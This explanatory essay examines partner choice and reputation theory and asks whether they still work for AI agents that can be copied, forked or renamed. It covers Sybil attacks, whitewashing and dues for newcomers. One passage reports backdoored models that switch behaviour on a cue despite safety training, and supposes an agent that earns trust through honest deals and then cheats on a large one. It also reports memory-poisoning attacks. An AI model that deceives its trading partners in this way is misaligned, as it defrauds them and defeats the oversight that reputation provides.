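# Partner choice and reputation among agents that can copy or fork themselves

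## Partner choice, reputation and what copying changes

Partner choice means selecting whom to cooperate with, and leaving or avoiding those who offer less than others do. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct, tied to a name or other identifier, that others use to decide how to treat it. Biologists and social scientists use the two ideas together to explain why people cooperate with non-relatives and, in some cases, why people care about fairness. These explanations concern humans, who each have one body and, for most purposes, one name, whereas a software agent can have many of both. An operator can start the same AI system a thousand times from one saved state, and on many websites anyone can open a new account in a few minutes. Partner choice and reputation may not still reward good conduct under those conditions, and they may not matter at all between two copies of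 one agent.

### How the freedom to leave favours fair division

*A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) examines the link between partner choice and fairness. It starts from joint work that benefits everyone who takes part. It distinguishes mutual benefit, where both the actor and the recipient gain, from altruism, where the recipient gains and the actor loses. Trading and group hunting are usually mutually beneficial. Two people who both gain from working together can still disagree over how much each should gain, and the theory explains how they settle this when either is free to leave.

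Suppose Ada and Ben produce 10 together. Ada could earn 4 with somebody else, and Ben has no other offer. Ada will turn down any share below 4, so Ben can keep at most 6. If a new partner then offers Ada 5, Ben can keep at most 5, although nothing about their work has changed. Offers to Ben limit Ada's share in the same way. If each could earn 4 elsewhere, Ada's share must be between 4 and 6, and if each could earn 5 elsewhere, only an equal split is acceptable to both.

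A model by André and Baumard gives a reason why each of them could get 5 elsewhere. Suppose chance decides at each meeting which partner is stronger, and by custom the stronger one keeps 8 and the weaker one takes 2. Someone who is strong half the time then averages 5, as they would under any other custom, because the two shares always add up to 10. So a weaker party offered 2 does better to walk away and try the next partner, provided that searching reduces their payoff only a little. If it reduces their payoff by 1, they should settle for 4. Equal division therefore comes from equal opportunities outside the deal and easy search, and does not depend on the partners' relative strength within it.

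The same reasoning gives unequal shares when people contribute unequal amounts. If Ada contributes three days and Ben one, she should get 7.5 and he should get 2.5. If she were offered only 6 and he got 4, she could refuse and spend her three days in three one-day roles like his, for a total of 12. Talented people should also get more, since any venture they join has at least one talented member and their prospects elsewhere are better. Baumard and colleagues cite field reports that fit this pattern. In group hunts among the Efe of the Ituri Forest, the hunter who shoots the first arrow gets on average 36% of the meat by weight, the owner of the dog that chased the animal gets 21%, and the hunter who shoots the second arrow gets 9%. These figures show that shares follow roles, but not that outside offers set the shares.

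There is better evidence that people choose partners and that this choice affects how people behave. Medieval traders, Jewish jewellers in New York and Chinese middlemen in South Asia all exchanged valuable goods without binding institutions. The risk that nobody would deal with them again kept them honest. In laboratory games, people pick the most cooperative players and gradually drop those who contribute less. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) had people choose between a rich but stingy partner and a poor but fair one. They put fairness before wealth, especially when wealth was liable to change.

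However, competition for partners does not always produce equal shares. In *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, Debove and colleagues (2015) point out that people who compete to be chosen in money-division experiments become over-generous or over-selfish, and they trace the difference to the players' outside options. DeScioli's commentary on the 2013 article makes a related point with a small market. Three buyers value a good at $9, $6 and $3, and three sellers can make it for $7, $4 and $1. If the buyer who values the good most trades with the seller who has the highest cost, and so on down the line, all six people can gain $1 each. If they compete, the price settles at $5. The $9 buyer and the $1 seller then gain $4 each, the $6 buyer and the $4 seller gain $1 each, and the other two gain nothing. Competition raises the total gain from $6 to $10 but makes the shares much less equal.

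Baumard and colleagues reply that people judge a partner over the whole length of a relationship. A shopkeeper who raises the price of snow shovels after a storm makes a short-term gain but damages a relationship that was worth more. This reply is good when the advantage shifts between partners, but weaker when the same side has the better options year after year. Guala, another commentator, says this happened after people took up farming. People living on fertile land surrounded by arid country had nowhere else to go, and moral codes developed that justified caste and absolute rule. In Guala's view, fairness is what bargaining produces when power happens to be roughly equal. This view matters for agents that can multiply, because multiplying changes who has which options.

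### Control, punishment and generosity

Older explanations of cooperation relied on partner control, in which a player rewards or punishes a fixed partner to change its behaviour. The standard example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Partner control can keep two players honest, but it does little to determine how fairly they share the gains. If the only alternative to a deal is no deal, a player offered the smaller part of a 9 to 1 split is still better off accepting, and the split can last as long as an equal one. With partner choice, a player responds to bad treatment by leaving, and need not care whether the other suffers. On coral reefs, for example, small cleaner fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish and sometimes cheat by eating the client's mucus. The client then swims to another cleaner.

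Partner choice and partner control overlap, since deserting a partner hurts it much as punishment would. *Biological trade and markets* (2016), a review, therefore treats choice as an extension of control, not a replacement for it. Choice seems to come more easily than control. In *From partner choice to equity*, Warneken (2013) notes that chimpanzees pick skilful helpers over clumsy ones, while evidence that they adjust their help to a partner's last move is weak to nonexistent. Warneken sees this as both support for the theory and a difficulty for it, because chimpanzees choose partners but lack human-like morality. Baumard and colleagues answer that humans cooperate in an open-ended range of activities, so they look for partners with a general disposition to be fair, and that being fair is probably the easiest way to seem fair.

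Rival theories centre on altruism and punishment. On this view, people are disposed to cooperate with strangers and to punish free riders even at a loss they will never recover, and these dispositions spread because groups that have them outgrow groups that don't. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak 2006) gives a simple condition for selection between groups to work. If helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b, then b/c must exceed 1 + n/m, where n is the largest size a group can reach and m is the number of groups. With ten groups of at most twenty members, the recipient's gain must be more than three times the helper's loss. The two theories differ on what people should prefer when fairness and the group's total welfare conflict. Group selection should favour the larger total, while partner choice should favour the fair division, since nobody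 accepts less than they could get elsewhere. Herbert Gintis, an economist who helped to build the rival theory, answered that his model already includes mutual benefit and that shunning is itself a punishment that leaves those who take part in it worse off.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, looked for situations in which the two approaches predict different behaviour. In each, subjects acted as if to improve their own gains from cooperation rather than to maintain the group's norms. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had successive groups of ten undergraduates play a game in which each player could contribute to a common pot and pay to punish those who did not. Punishment worked better when more players joined in. In one version, each group left written advice that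 the experimenters read aloud to the next, and the groups learned over time to coordinate their punishment. Punishment can therefore spread as a custom once a group has a way to pass it on. This is compatible with partner choice having come first.

In *Competitive morality* (2013), a commentary on the same article, Roberts accepts partner choice but disputes the conclusion, arguing that competition to be chosen can push people past fairness into generosity. People first build a reputation for cooperating and then pair off. If a generous reputation attracts a better partner, people can gain by giving away more than a fair share in the first stage. This requires that potential partners differ in quality, that public conduct reliably predicts later conduct, and that both sides do the choosing. In one of Roberts's experiments with Sylwester, the people who gave most to a common pot went on to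 the most profitable partnerships. Baumard and colleagues respond that partner choice affects both how people divide the gains and how much they cooperate, and that Roberts is describing the second effect. The distinction is sound, but in drawing it they concede that a person looking for partners may have reason to be better than fair. Of Roberts's three conditions, copying most directly threatens the requirement that public conduct predict later conduct.

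### Reputation and the chance of knowing a record

A chooser can avoid a cheat without first being a victim only if it can learn how the cheat treated others. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when one person helps another and a third, who has heard about it, later helps the helper. Nowak compares it to money. Barter needs two people who each have what the other wants, while reputation, like money, lets somebody earn in one place and spend in another.

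In the simplest model two strangers meet once. One can pay c to give the other b. The two will never meet again, but each knows the other's record with probability q. Cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and defectors help nobody. A cooperator among cooperators receives b and pays c, for a net gain of b − c. A defector among cooperators pays nothing and collects b only from those who do not know its record, which comes to b(1 − q) on average. Cooperators do better when b − c is greater than b(1 − q), and this simplifies to

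q > c/b.

If helping lowers the giver's payoff by c = 2 and raises the recipient's by b = 10, cooperation holds as long as q, the fraction of other people's records that each person knows, is above 0.2. Cooperation needs a higher q to start than to continue. A single cooperator has better than chance odds of taking over a finite population of defectors only if q exceeds 3c/(b + 2c), or about 0.43 here.

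Keeping q high takes a lot of effort, because people have to remember their own dealings, follow everyone else's, and use language to gather and spread gossip. Nowak presumes that selection for indirect reciprocity and for language played a decisive part in the evolution of human intelligence. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (2022) instead uses this effort to support the rival theory, arguing that tracking everyone's record becomes so much harder as groups grow that large societies also need punishment.

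Records can also be wrong. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out which rules of judgement remain stable despite mistakes. A rule specifies how to treat people with good and bad names, and how each act changes the actor's name. Under the best-known cooperative rules, the "leading eight", good people help good people and stay good by doing so, while anyone who refuses a good person becomes bad. A good person may refuse a bad one without losing their good name, and a bad person can recover by helping a good one. Under the simpler rules, a good name is worth exactly b in the long run, where b is the benefit of being helped. If a share μ of judgements is reversed, helping a good person is still worthwhile when (1 − 2μ)b is greater than c, the cost of helping. With a cost of 2 and a benefit of 10, the rule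 remains stable as long as fewer than four in ten judgements are wrong.

That wide margin suggests that honest error is not the main danger to reputation. But Glynatsi and colleagues assume that everyone knows every reputation and agrees on it, and both models assume that a record stays with whoever earned it. If people know three records in ten, q is 0.3, well above the threshold of 0.2. But if half of the defectors drop their names before the next meeting, and cooperators keep helping strangers, the effective value of q falls to 0.15 and defectors do better than cooperators.

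### What the human case takes for granted

An anthropologist's description of the Chenchu, a foraging people of India, shows that partner choice among humans depends on facts that usually go unstated. A Chenchu man who quarrels with his group can leave it, but he can usually join only two or three others, and if he is notorious for bad conduct, he may find that none will have him for long. The threat of exclusion works because he has the same face and name in every camp, people there remember what they have heard about him, and he cannot send someone else in his place.

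The division of gains also depends on each agent having only one body. Another partner's offer of 4 protects Ada only because she cannot work in two places. Suppose she can start a second Ada for a running cost of 1. She can then accept both that offer and Ben's, so she no longer needs at least 4 from Ben, and any share above 1 leaves her better off than refusing. Or suppose Ben can start a second Ben to do Ada's part of the work, also for 1. He then has no reason to pay her more than 1, unless she can do the same, in which case they have no reason to work together. In both cases, outside options still determine what each agent will accept, but the options have changed, and equal division no longer follows from them.

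Reputation is useful only if those choosing a partner remember what an agent did and the agent is still enough like its past self for that memory to apply. A person who broke a promise last year is still more or less the same person, but an agent restarted from a state saved before it made a promise has no memory of making it. A partner who holds the agent to that promise is relying on a record the agent itself lacks.

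It takes about two decades to raise an adult, so when everyone shuns a person, neither that person nor their family can quickly make up the loss. But if an owner can create a new agent for almost nothing, shunning the old one may do the owner almost no harm.

### Copies, forks and false names

An identifier is the name, account or key by which others know an agent. A controller is the person, firm or AI system that decides what a set of identifiers does, and one controller can hold many identifiers. A copy is a second running agent that starts from the same saved state or model as the first, as when someone opens the same chatbot in two browser windows. A fork is a copy that continues separately and acquires its own memories, instructions or other changes. All the copies and forks that descend from one original make up a lineage.

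When new identifiers are easy to get, two forms of cheating become easier. Whitewashing means dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one, as when a seller with terrible ratings closes the account and opens another. In a Sybil attack, one controller poses as many independent parties, like a restaurant owner who writes twenty glowing reviews under twenty names. One person can do both without copying an agent, but copying makes them easier to sustain because each false party can have a running agent behind it that answers messages and does business. A defence against whitewashing can fail to stop a Sybil attack, because whitewashing removes bad records while a Sybil attack creates false good ones.

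Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether partner choice and reputation still reward cooperation between lineages, or more generally between parties with different controllers and different aims, when either side can change its name or copy itself.

On the pessimistic view, reputation fails when identities are easy to replace, because agents can discard bad records and fabricate good ones, so records neither deter cheating nor help others choose partners. A more hopeful view is that cooperation survives if newcomers must accept poor treatment or make a payment (their "dues") before others trust them, since a cheat who changes names has to start over each time. A third view is that the record should be attached to something harder to replace than an account, such as the owner, the firm or the whole lineage, so that it still applies when an agent takes a new name.

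The other question is whether copies within a single lineage need norms, meaning rules of conduct that members follow, expect of each other and enforce at least by disapproval or exclusion. Much depends on what the copies want. If two copies both want a certain patient to recover, they share a goal and rank every outcome alike. If each wants to be the one that gets paid, their interests are opposed even though they have the same character. Some hold that copies with a shared goal need no norms, because none of them has anything to gain by cheating another. Others hold that copies' goals or dispositions change after they separate, so a lineage that lasts long enough will need norms among its own members for much the same reasons that strangers do.

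## The case that cheap identities defeat reputation

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) contains the fullest statement of the pessimistic view. It covers agents built on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. People now use these agents to book travel, negotiate contracts and manage investments, and several groups have proposed giving them track records and ratings like those of eBay sellers. Hu and colleagues think this cannot work, and not only because reviews can be faked. A bad rating disciplines someone who persists, remembers and cares about losing a good name, and they argue that a language-model agent does none of these.

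### Reputation as a feedback loop

In their account, people use reputation both to learn about an agent and to punish it. When an agent acts, the people around it judge what it did and reward or punish it. Their judgements form a reputation, which affects how far strangers trust the agent and whether they give it work. People then judge its conduct in that work, and the cycle repeats. An Uber driver with a low rating may lose passengers, and Uber can remove drivers whose ratings fall below a threshold, so drivers have a reason to behave well on every trip.

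Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for reputation to work. The agent must keep one identity over time, and its past behaviour must predict its future behaviour. The same parties must meet repeatedly. Both the agent and the community must remember what happened, and outsiders must be able to observe it or get reliable reports of it. Losing a good name must hurt the agent, and a new name must be hard to get. Others must see what happens to offenders and learn from it. They argue that humans meet these conditions more or less automatically, because each human has a body that lasts, feels pain and is very hard to duplicate.

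Not all eight seem necessary. A client fish that swims away from a cheating cleaner is better off whether or not the cleaner minds. People also choose vacuum cleaners by their reviews, though a vacuum cleaner can't feel shame. Hu and colleagues partly allow for this, since they distinguish trust in an agent's intentions from reliance on its regular behaviour. But they object that these agents don't behave regularly enough to be relied on. Much of their case therefore depends on whether an agent's record predicts what it will do next.

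### Four features of language-model agents

An agent of this kind consists of a model, a prompt with its instructions, a store of memories, a set of tools and the code that connects them. Its operator can replace any of these and keep the agent's name, which is all that a rating attaches to. Hu and colleagues compare such an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace it plank by plank in the old puzzle. Most of the agents in a 2025 index run on one of three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so products with different names often differ only in how their makers have configured them.

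A few lines in a prompt can also give the same model a different persona. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues cite, assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Personas also drift even when the prompt stays the same, especially in philosophical or therapy-like conversations.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and later events don't change them. An agent can keep memories in an outside store, but its operator can wipe or edit them, and in one study attackers planted false ones 98.2% of the time just by sending queries. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", where someone writes in an agent's context that it has served a sentence for misconduct. The agent may well express remorse, but the remorse disappears when the context resets.

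Finally, one model can run millions of agents at once, and an operator who has to delete one of them can start an identical agent within seconds.

Detachable memory and easy replacement make agents harder to punish but no harder to predict. Two agents with the same model, prompt and tools are probably more alike than any two people, so the conduct of one is good evidence about the other, and a thousand copies can build up a record much faster than one person could. A more serious worry is that an agent may behave well while it is earning trust and change once it has something to gain. Researchers have trained models to switch behaviour on a cue, and safety training did not stop them from doing so. Human swindlers also build trust before they cheat, but they work slowly and often give themselves away. An agent could complete thousands of small, honest deals in a few hours and then cheat on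 one large one.

### Three ways a record comes apart from conduct

The simplest way is to change what runs behind the name. A firm could earn good ratings with an expensive model and then substitute a cheap one. This can happen without fraud, because companies that host models routinely update them without notice and the ratings stay the same. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that when the version changes, the old evidence should expire and the agent should have to pass its checks again. For this to work, someone has to detect changes and decide which ones count. An operator could rewrite the prompt and keep the ratings if only a new model counted, but if every new memory counted, no agent would keep a record long enough for it to be useful.

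An operator can also start afresh by whitewashing, which for software costs almost nothing.

The remaining method is to clone an agent that people already trust. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and trains an imitation on its answers. The attacker can then modify the imitation and offer it under another name. Hu and colleagues call this "fork laundering" and argue that the clone gains credibility by resembling the original. This is their least convincing example, because a clone under a new name has no ratings. The resemblance helps only with people who judge agents by how they seem in use, and those people are not relying on reputation.

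### One controller with many names

Delays that deter whitewashing may do little against a Sybil attack. If nobody trusts a newcomer for the first month, a cheat who starts over under a new name after every fraud loses a month each time, but someone with a thousand accounts can let them all wait out the same month. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a paper on markets for AI agents, separates the two threats and models only the decision to keep or abandon a reputation. Friedman and Resnick's theorem about easily replaced pseudonyms also concerns whitewashing.

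Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, examined whether a computer can tell how many separate parties it is dealing with when it knows them only through their messages. The model's assumptions favor the defender, since every message arrives and nobody can jam the network or break the encryption. But the computer has no trusted authority to ask, so it can only test strangers itself or accept those that others vouch for.

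To prove that two strangers are distinct, a computer has to set a task too big for one of them, such as a hard puzzle with a time limit. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 500 times that participant's computing power can solve 500 puzzles at once and pass as 500 people. The computer must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one machine to pass the test under one name, then another, and so on without limit.

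Vouching makes things worse. Suppose the computer accepts any stranger for whom ten accepted parties vouch. An attacker strong enough to get ten false names accepted can then have those ten vouch for as many more as it likes. Even a weak attacker can succeed if honest participants run their tests at different times. If there are 1,000 of them, an attacker with no more power than the weakest can show a different name to each group of ten and end up with 100 names, each with ten honest participants to vouch for it.

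Without an authority, the defence holds only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests everyone at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceeds the number who are dishonest. Douceur reasonably considered these conditions unrealistic in any large system. The result does not rule out using a trusted authority, and some systems already rely on one implicitly, for instance when they tell users apart by internet addresses that a central body allocates. It also does not show that holding many names helps an attacker. A Sybil attack would not harm a reputation system in which extra names brought no advantage.

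### The theorem of Cheng and Friedman

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, asked whether such a system can exist. They represented a community as a graph in which each participant is a node and an arrow from A to B means that A trusts B. A reputation function gives each node in the graph a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of arrows, so that, as Traupman explains, relabelling the nodes makes no difference. It is Sybil-proof if nobody can use false identities to match or overtake a participant who used to rank higher. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, except useless ones that give everybody the same score.

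The proof works by duplicating the trust graph. Suppose there are four traders, where A, B and C all trust D, and D trusts A. Any sensible function ranks D first and puts B and C, whom nobody trusts, at the bottom. C then opens four false accounts, A\*, B\*, C\* and D\*, and copies the trust links, so that A\*, B\* and C\* trust D\*, and D\* trusts A\*. Swapping every node with its double would leave the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric function must give D\* the same score as D. C, who was tied for last, therefore controls an account that ranks as high as D.

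PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, is symmetric. It rates a page highly if other highly rated pages link to it. With its usual settings, it gives D a score of 0.48 and C a score of 0.04 in the original graph. In the doubled graph, D and D\* get 0.24 each. Adding one more false account that trusts D\* ranks D\* above D.

Duplicating a large network would be laborious, but Loiseau's university lectures *Network Economics* (2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric function is Sybil-proof even if the attacker can add only one node. For every such function, one extra node is enough on some graph, though not necessarily on every graph. The theorem applies only when the arrows alone determine the scores. If the function also used each account's age or a deposit paid by its owner, the two halves of the duplicated graph would no longer be identical.

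### Measuring trust from a known starting point

Another solution is to give up symmetry and measure trust from one particular node. Suppose B is choosing whom to deal with. B trusts D, and D trusts A, so D and A get positive scores. C's false accounts all score zero, however many there are, because no path of arrows leads from B to any of them. *MeritRank* (2022) calls such measures "personalised reputation" because the scores depend on which participant they are measured from.

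When the arrows have sizes, such as amounts of money spent, a common measure is maximum flow. Each arrow is like a pipe whose capacity is the arrow's size, and a node's score is the most water that could reach it from B. If the trust that honest participants place in all of C's accounts adds up to 5, none of those accounts can score more than 5, because all the water reaching them has to come through the pipes from honest participants. C can add any number of pipes between its own accounts without raising this limit.

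Under maximum flow, an agent can still raise its rank by withdrawing its trust in a rival. Suppose B trusts X with 3 and Y with 2, and X trusts Y with 3. Y scores 5 and X scores 3. If X withdraws its trust in Y, Y drops to 2 and X ranks higher. Loiseau therefore lists maximum flow as secure against attackers who want a higher score but not against those who want a higher rank. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) lists it as secure against both, apparently because attackers in its model can add links but not remove them. PathRank, which ranks nodes by how short a path of trust leads to them, prevents this manipulation because any node that could cut the shortest path to a rival is already closer to the starting point and so ranks higher.

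Stannat and colleagues raise the more serious problem that these guarantees cover each identity separately. Even if each of C's accounts can score at most 5, C can open a thousand accounts that all score 5 and use each one to ask for work or favours. C's total gain has no limit, even though its honest contribution was small. This weakness matters more when a working agent runs every account and can use whatever it obtains.

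Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, tested measures of this type on 66 million real payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent. A buyer rates an unfamiliar provider by looking at where else the other customers of its existing providers spend money. A false customer can influence the rating only by spending real money at one of those existing providers. Ramji and colleagues prove that the rating of an attacker's provider cannot exceed the amount the attacker has spent there, however many identities the attacker creates.

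They then calculated how much an attacker would have had to spend to rank first on every one of the lists for 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. The attack would have cost $358 if buyers simply counted the customers they shared with each provider, and $8,259, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent, under the best of the new measures. The two methods were almost equally accurate, and each gave first place to the provider that the buyer chose next in about 23% of cases. But an attacker targeting only the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, could have reached the top of that buyer's list for $291. The guarantee also has the gap that Stannat and colleagues describe, because once false customers have spent enough at honest providers, they can pass money to a hundred of the attacker's providers almost as cheaply as to one.

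These measures escape the theorem but have drawbacks. In the example with four traders, C would score zero even if it were an honest newcomer. A buyer with no history cannot rate anybody, and a provider has no rating until a customer with the right connections tries it. Scores also differ between observers, so a provider that cheats one circle of customers may keep its good reputation in another, whereas the notorious Chenchu man was known in every camp. The measures also depend on an honest starting point. Ramji and colleagues assume that the attacker controls none of the buyer's existing providers and that no honest customer has ever paid the provider it wants to promote. Their proof does not cover a provider that gives good service for a month and then switches to a worse model.

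Some defences spread trust outward from several honest participants instead of one buyer. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes two, SybilGuard and SybilRank, which assume that honest participants have many links with each other and few with false accounts. Attackers can defeat such methods by working at the edges of the network.

Hu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for language-model agents. Cheng and Friedman ruled out only symmetric functions, and they also gave conditions under which asymmetric ones succeed. The payment data do support Hu and colleagues' separate point about the need for repeated dealings. Of the 136,646 buyers whom Ramji and colleagues identified over 90 days, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. Some of the others may have kept buying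 through new wallets, which would also weaken reputation.

### Companies and memory

Companies have no bodies either. They replace their staff, premises and products while keeping their names, yet many have good reputations and work to protect them. Hu and colleagues reply that a company's reputation depends on the people behind it, because shareholders lose money, employees lose their jobs and executives may face prosecution. This is true, but in saying so they concede that something without a body can have a working reputation as long as people with something to lose stand behind it. They accept that today's commercial AI services have identifiable operators in that position. They expect this to change as agents delegate to other agents and the humans in charge understand less of what happens in their name, and they point to a few agents that already control their own money. Their reply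 therefore depends on a forecast about who will be accountable for agents, and they give no reason why reputation should fail for an agent whose owner is easy to find.

Another objection is that future agents will have better memories, and that an agent able to keep learning after training might reform if it suffered for cheating. Hu and colleagues answer that a model that keeps learning also keeps changing, so its past would be a worse guide to its future, and that operators could still swap its parts and make copies. The point about change is weak, because a person who stops cheating after being caught has also changed, which was the purpose of the punishment. Continual learning would harm reputation only if agents changed in ways that had little to do with how others treated them. The point about copies is much stronger, since an operator could let an agent take the blame for a fraud and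 then restore a version saved beforehand.

Hu and colleagues recommend replacing reputation with constraints set in advance: a cryptographic link between an agent's name and its exact configuration, constant monitoring, and automatic restriction or shutdown when the agent departs from its declared behaviour. Any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation, so their alternative still uses reputation, but only for the configuration that earned it.

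## The case that cooperation survives if newcomers pay

A cheat who drops a bad name becomes a newcomer, so changing names gains them nothing if newcomers fare badly enough. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how badly newcomers have to fare and how much cooperation is lost as a result.

Some of their examples came from early internet support groups. One woman won sympathy in an eating-disorder chat group by claiming to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse. After they banished her, she joined another group, where she soon claimed to be dying of AIDS. In another case, someone who said she was 15 deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards, many members stopped posting, and the group began to check that people were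 parents, which put off some genuine newcomers.

### The model

In each round, players play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. After each round, a fraction *a* of the players leave for reasons unrelated to the game and the same number of new players arrive, so the average stay is 1/*a* rounds. Everyone can see the full record of every identifier, but new identifiers are free, and nobody can tell whether a new one belongs to a new player or an old one. Players also make occasional mistakes, such as hitting the wrong key or losing a connection. Friedman and Resnick measure welfare by the average payoff per player per round, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

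With permanent names, a simple rule keeps almost everyone cooperating. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and defect against anyone who broke it. Breaking the rule gains a player 1 now but loses them 2 in the next round if they are still there, so it is worthwhile only if more than half of the players leave each round. If 1% of moves are mistakes, welfare is still at least 0.98.

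When new names are free, this rule fails because players who follow it trust newcomers. A player can cheat, take a new name, meet another partner and cheat again, collecting 2 every round.

One way to stop players from escaping punishment by taking a new name is for everybody to defect forever once anyone has defected, so that the punishment falls on the whole population. In theory this produces full cooperation, but a single mistake ends it permanently, and one malicious player could too. A milder version, in which everyone defects for a few rounds and then cooperates again, fails in large populations. If 10,000 players each make one mistake in 1,000 moves, there are about ten mistakes in every round, so the punishment never stops.

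### How dues work

Friedman and Resnick's own solution puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Veterans cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability q, as decided by a public random draw each round. A newcomer who follows this rule is a veteran from the next round on. Veterans who defect when the draw calls for it keep their good standing, because the rule requires them to defect. Everybody defects against anyone who breaks the rule, so a rule-breaker does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

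To find the smallest q that works, consider a veteran who is tempted to cheat. Cheating gains 1. With probability 1 − a the cheat is still there in the next round and has to return as a newcomer. In a round when veterans collect, a newcomer who meets a veteran gets −1, where a veteran would have got 1, a difference of 2. A newcomer who meets another newcomer gets 1, where a veteran would have collected dues and got 2, a difference of 1. Since a share a of the players are newcomers, the average loss from returning under a new name is

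q[2(1 − a) + a] = q(2 − a).

Cheating does not pay if (1 − a) × q(2 − a) is at least 1, which means that

q ≥ 1/((1 − a)(2 − a)).

Two cooperators get 2 between them, while a cooperator and a defector get 1, so each defection lowers the total by 1 and welfare equals 1 minus the share of players who defect. Only veterans collecting dues defect on purpose. Veterans make up 1 − a of the population, and each meets a newcomer with probability a and then defects with probability q. With the smallest sufficient q, the share who defect is a/(2 − a), so welfare is 1 − a/(2 − a).

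| Share replaced each round (a) | Average stay in rounds | Smallest sufficient q | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.51 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.889 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.84 | 0.824 |

A player who stays for 100 rounds therefore loses about half a point out of 100. Newcomers lose more than this at first but get some of it back later by collecting dues from others.

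Dues in real communities take many forms. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people arranged trades online for cards from the game *Magic*, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would reciprocate.

### What free names cost

Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does much better than dues, even though dues seem unfair to honest newcomers. When a is below 0.3, the population is large and mistakes are rare, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) has average welfare noticeably above 1 − a/(2 − a). The proof uses the fact that veterans must on average be enough better off than newcomers that they don't gain by cheating and starting again. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans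 to defect against newcomers, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran.

Friedman and Resnick found that cooperation survives when pseudonyms are free, but that free pseudonyms reduce welfare by about 0.5% when one player in a hundred leaves each round and about 5% when one in ten does. The theorem shows that this loss can't be eliminated, but that result depends on the setting. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, for instance, an analysis of anonymous dealings between two communities, shows that full cooperation is possible with names that nobody can verify, provided that the players are patient enough.

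Players could spare some newcomers by waiving dues after any round without a defection, but such rounds hardly ever occur in a large population. Feldman and Chuang's survey of file-sharing networks, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, describes another policy, which treats strangers according to how recent strangers behaved. That should help when whitewashers are few. But a controller with many copies has an obvious way to exploit it, by sending in honest newcomers first and cheats once newcomers are being treated well.

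The loss from dues depends on turnover. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2006) reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*. They found that penalties on all newcomers hurt performance significantly only when many users come and go. The theorem's turnover limit of 0.3 corresponds to an average stay of just over three rounds. Dues in a single round stop working at a turnover of about 0.38, because q reaches 1 there and veterans cannot take any more.

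Mass copying could push turnover past these limits, but it doesn't have to. If an operator starts a new agent under a new name for every job and deletes it afterwards, no agent has a future to protect and a is close to 1. But the operator could instead have a thousand short-lived agents work in turn under one lasting name, in which case turnover depends on how long the name lasts. Copying can also bring in newcomers without anyone leaving. If the population doubled every round, half of all players would be newcomers. By the same arithmetic, q would have to be at least 2/3 and welfare would be about 0.83, which is a real loss but still much closer to full cooperation than to none.

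### When successful strategies spread

Friedman and Resnick ask whether a player who understands the whole system would want to cheat. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, ask instead which strategies spread if higher-earning strategies gain followers. In their model, whitewashers always defect and change names after every meeting.

The model starts with tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates with strangers, so a whitewasher who defects under a new name each round gets 5 every time, while tit-for-tat players get only 3 from each other. Trusting strangers only some of the time does not help, since whitewashers still do better unless the probability of trust is zero. Charging for new names does help. If w is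 the chance of another round, whitewashers cannot invade when a name costs more than 2/w, or about 2.2 when w is 0.9. They gain nothing by keeping each name for several rounds to reduce the expense. When names cost less than 4, it is best for them to change every round. When names cost more than 4, it is best never to change, which makes them ordinary defectors that tit-for-tat can resist.

Partner choice helps somewhat. With these payoffs, a small group that plays tit-for-tat and sometimes trusts strangers can spread in a population of whitewashers if between a quarter and a third of its members' dealings are with each other. But whitewashers can invade again later, so the group has to keep choosing its partners.

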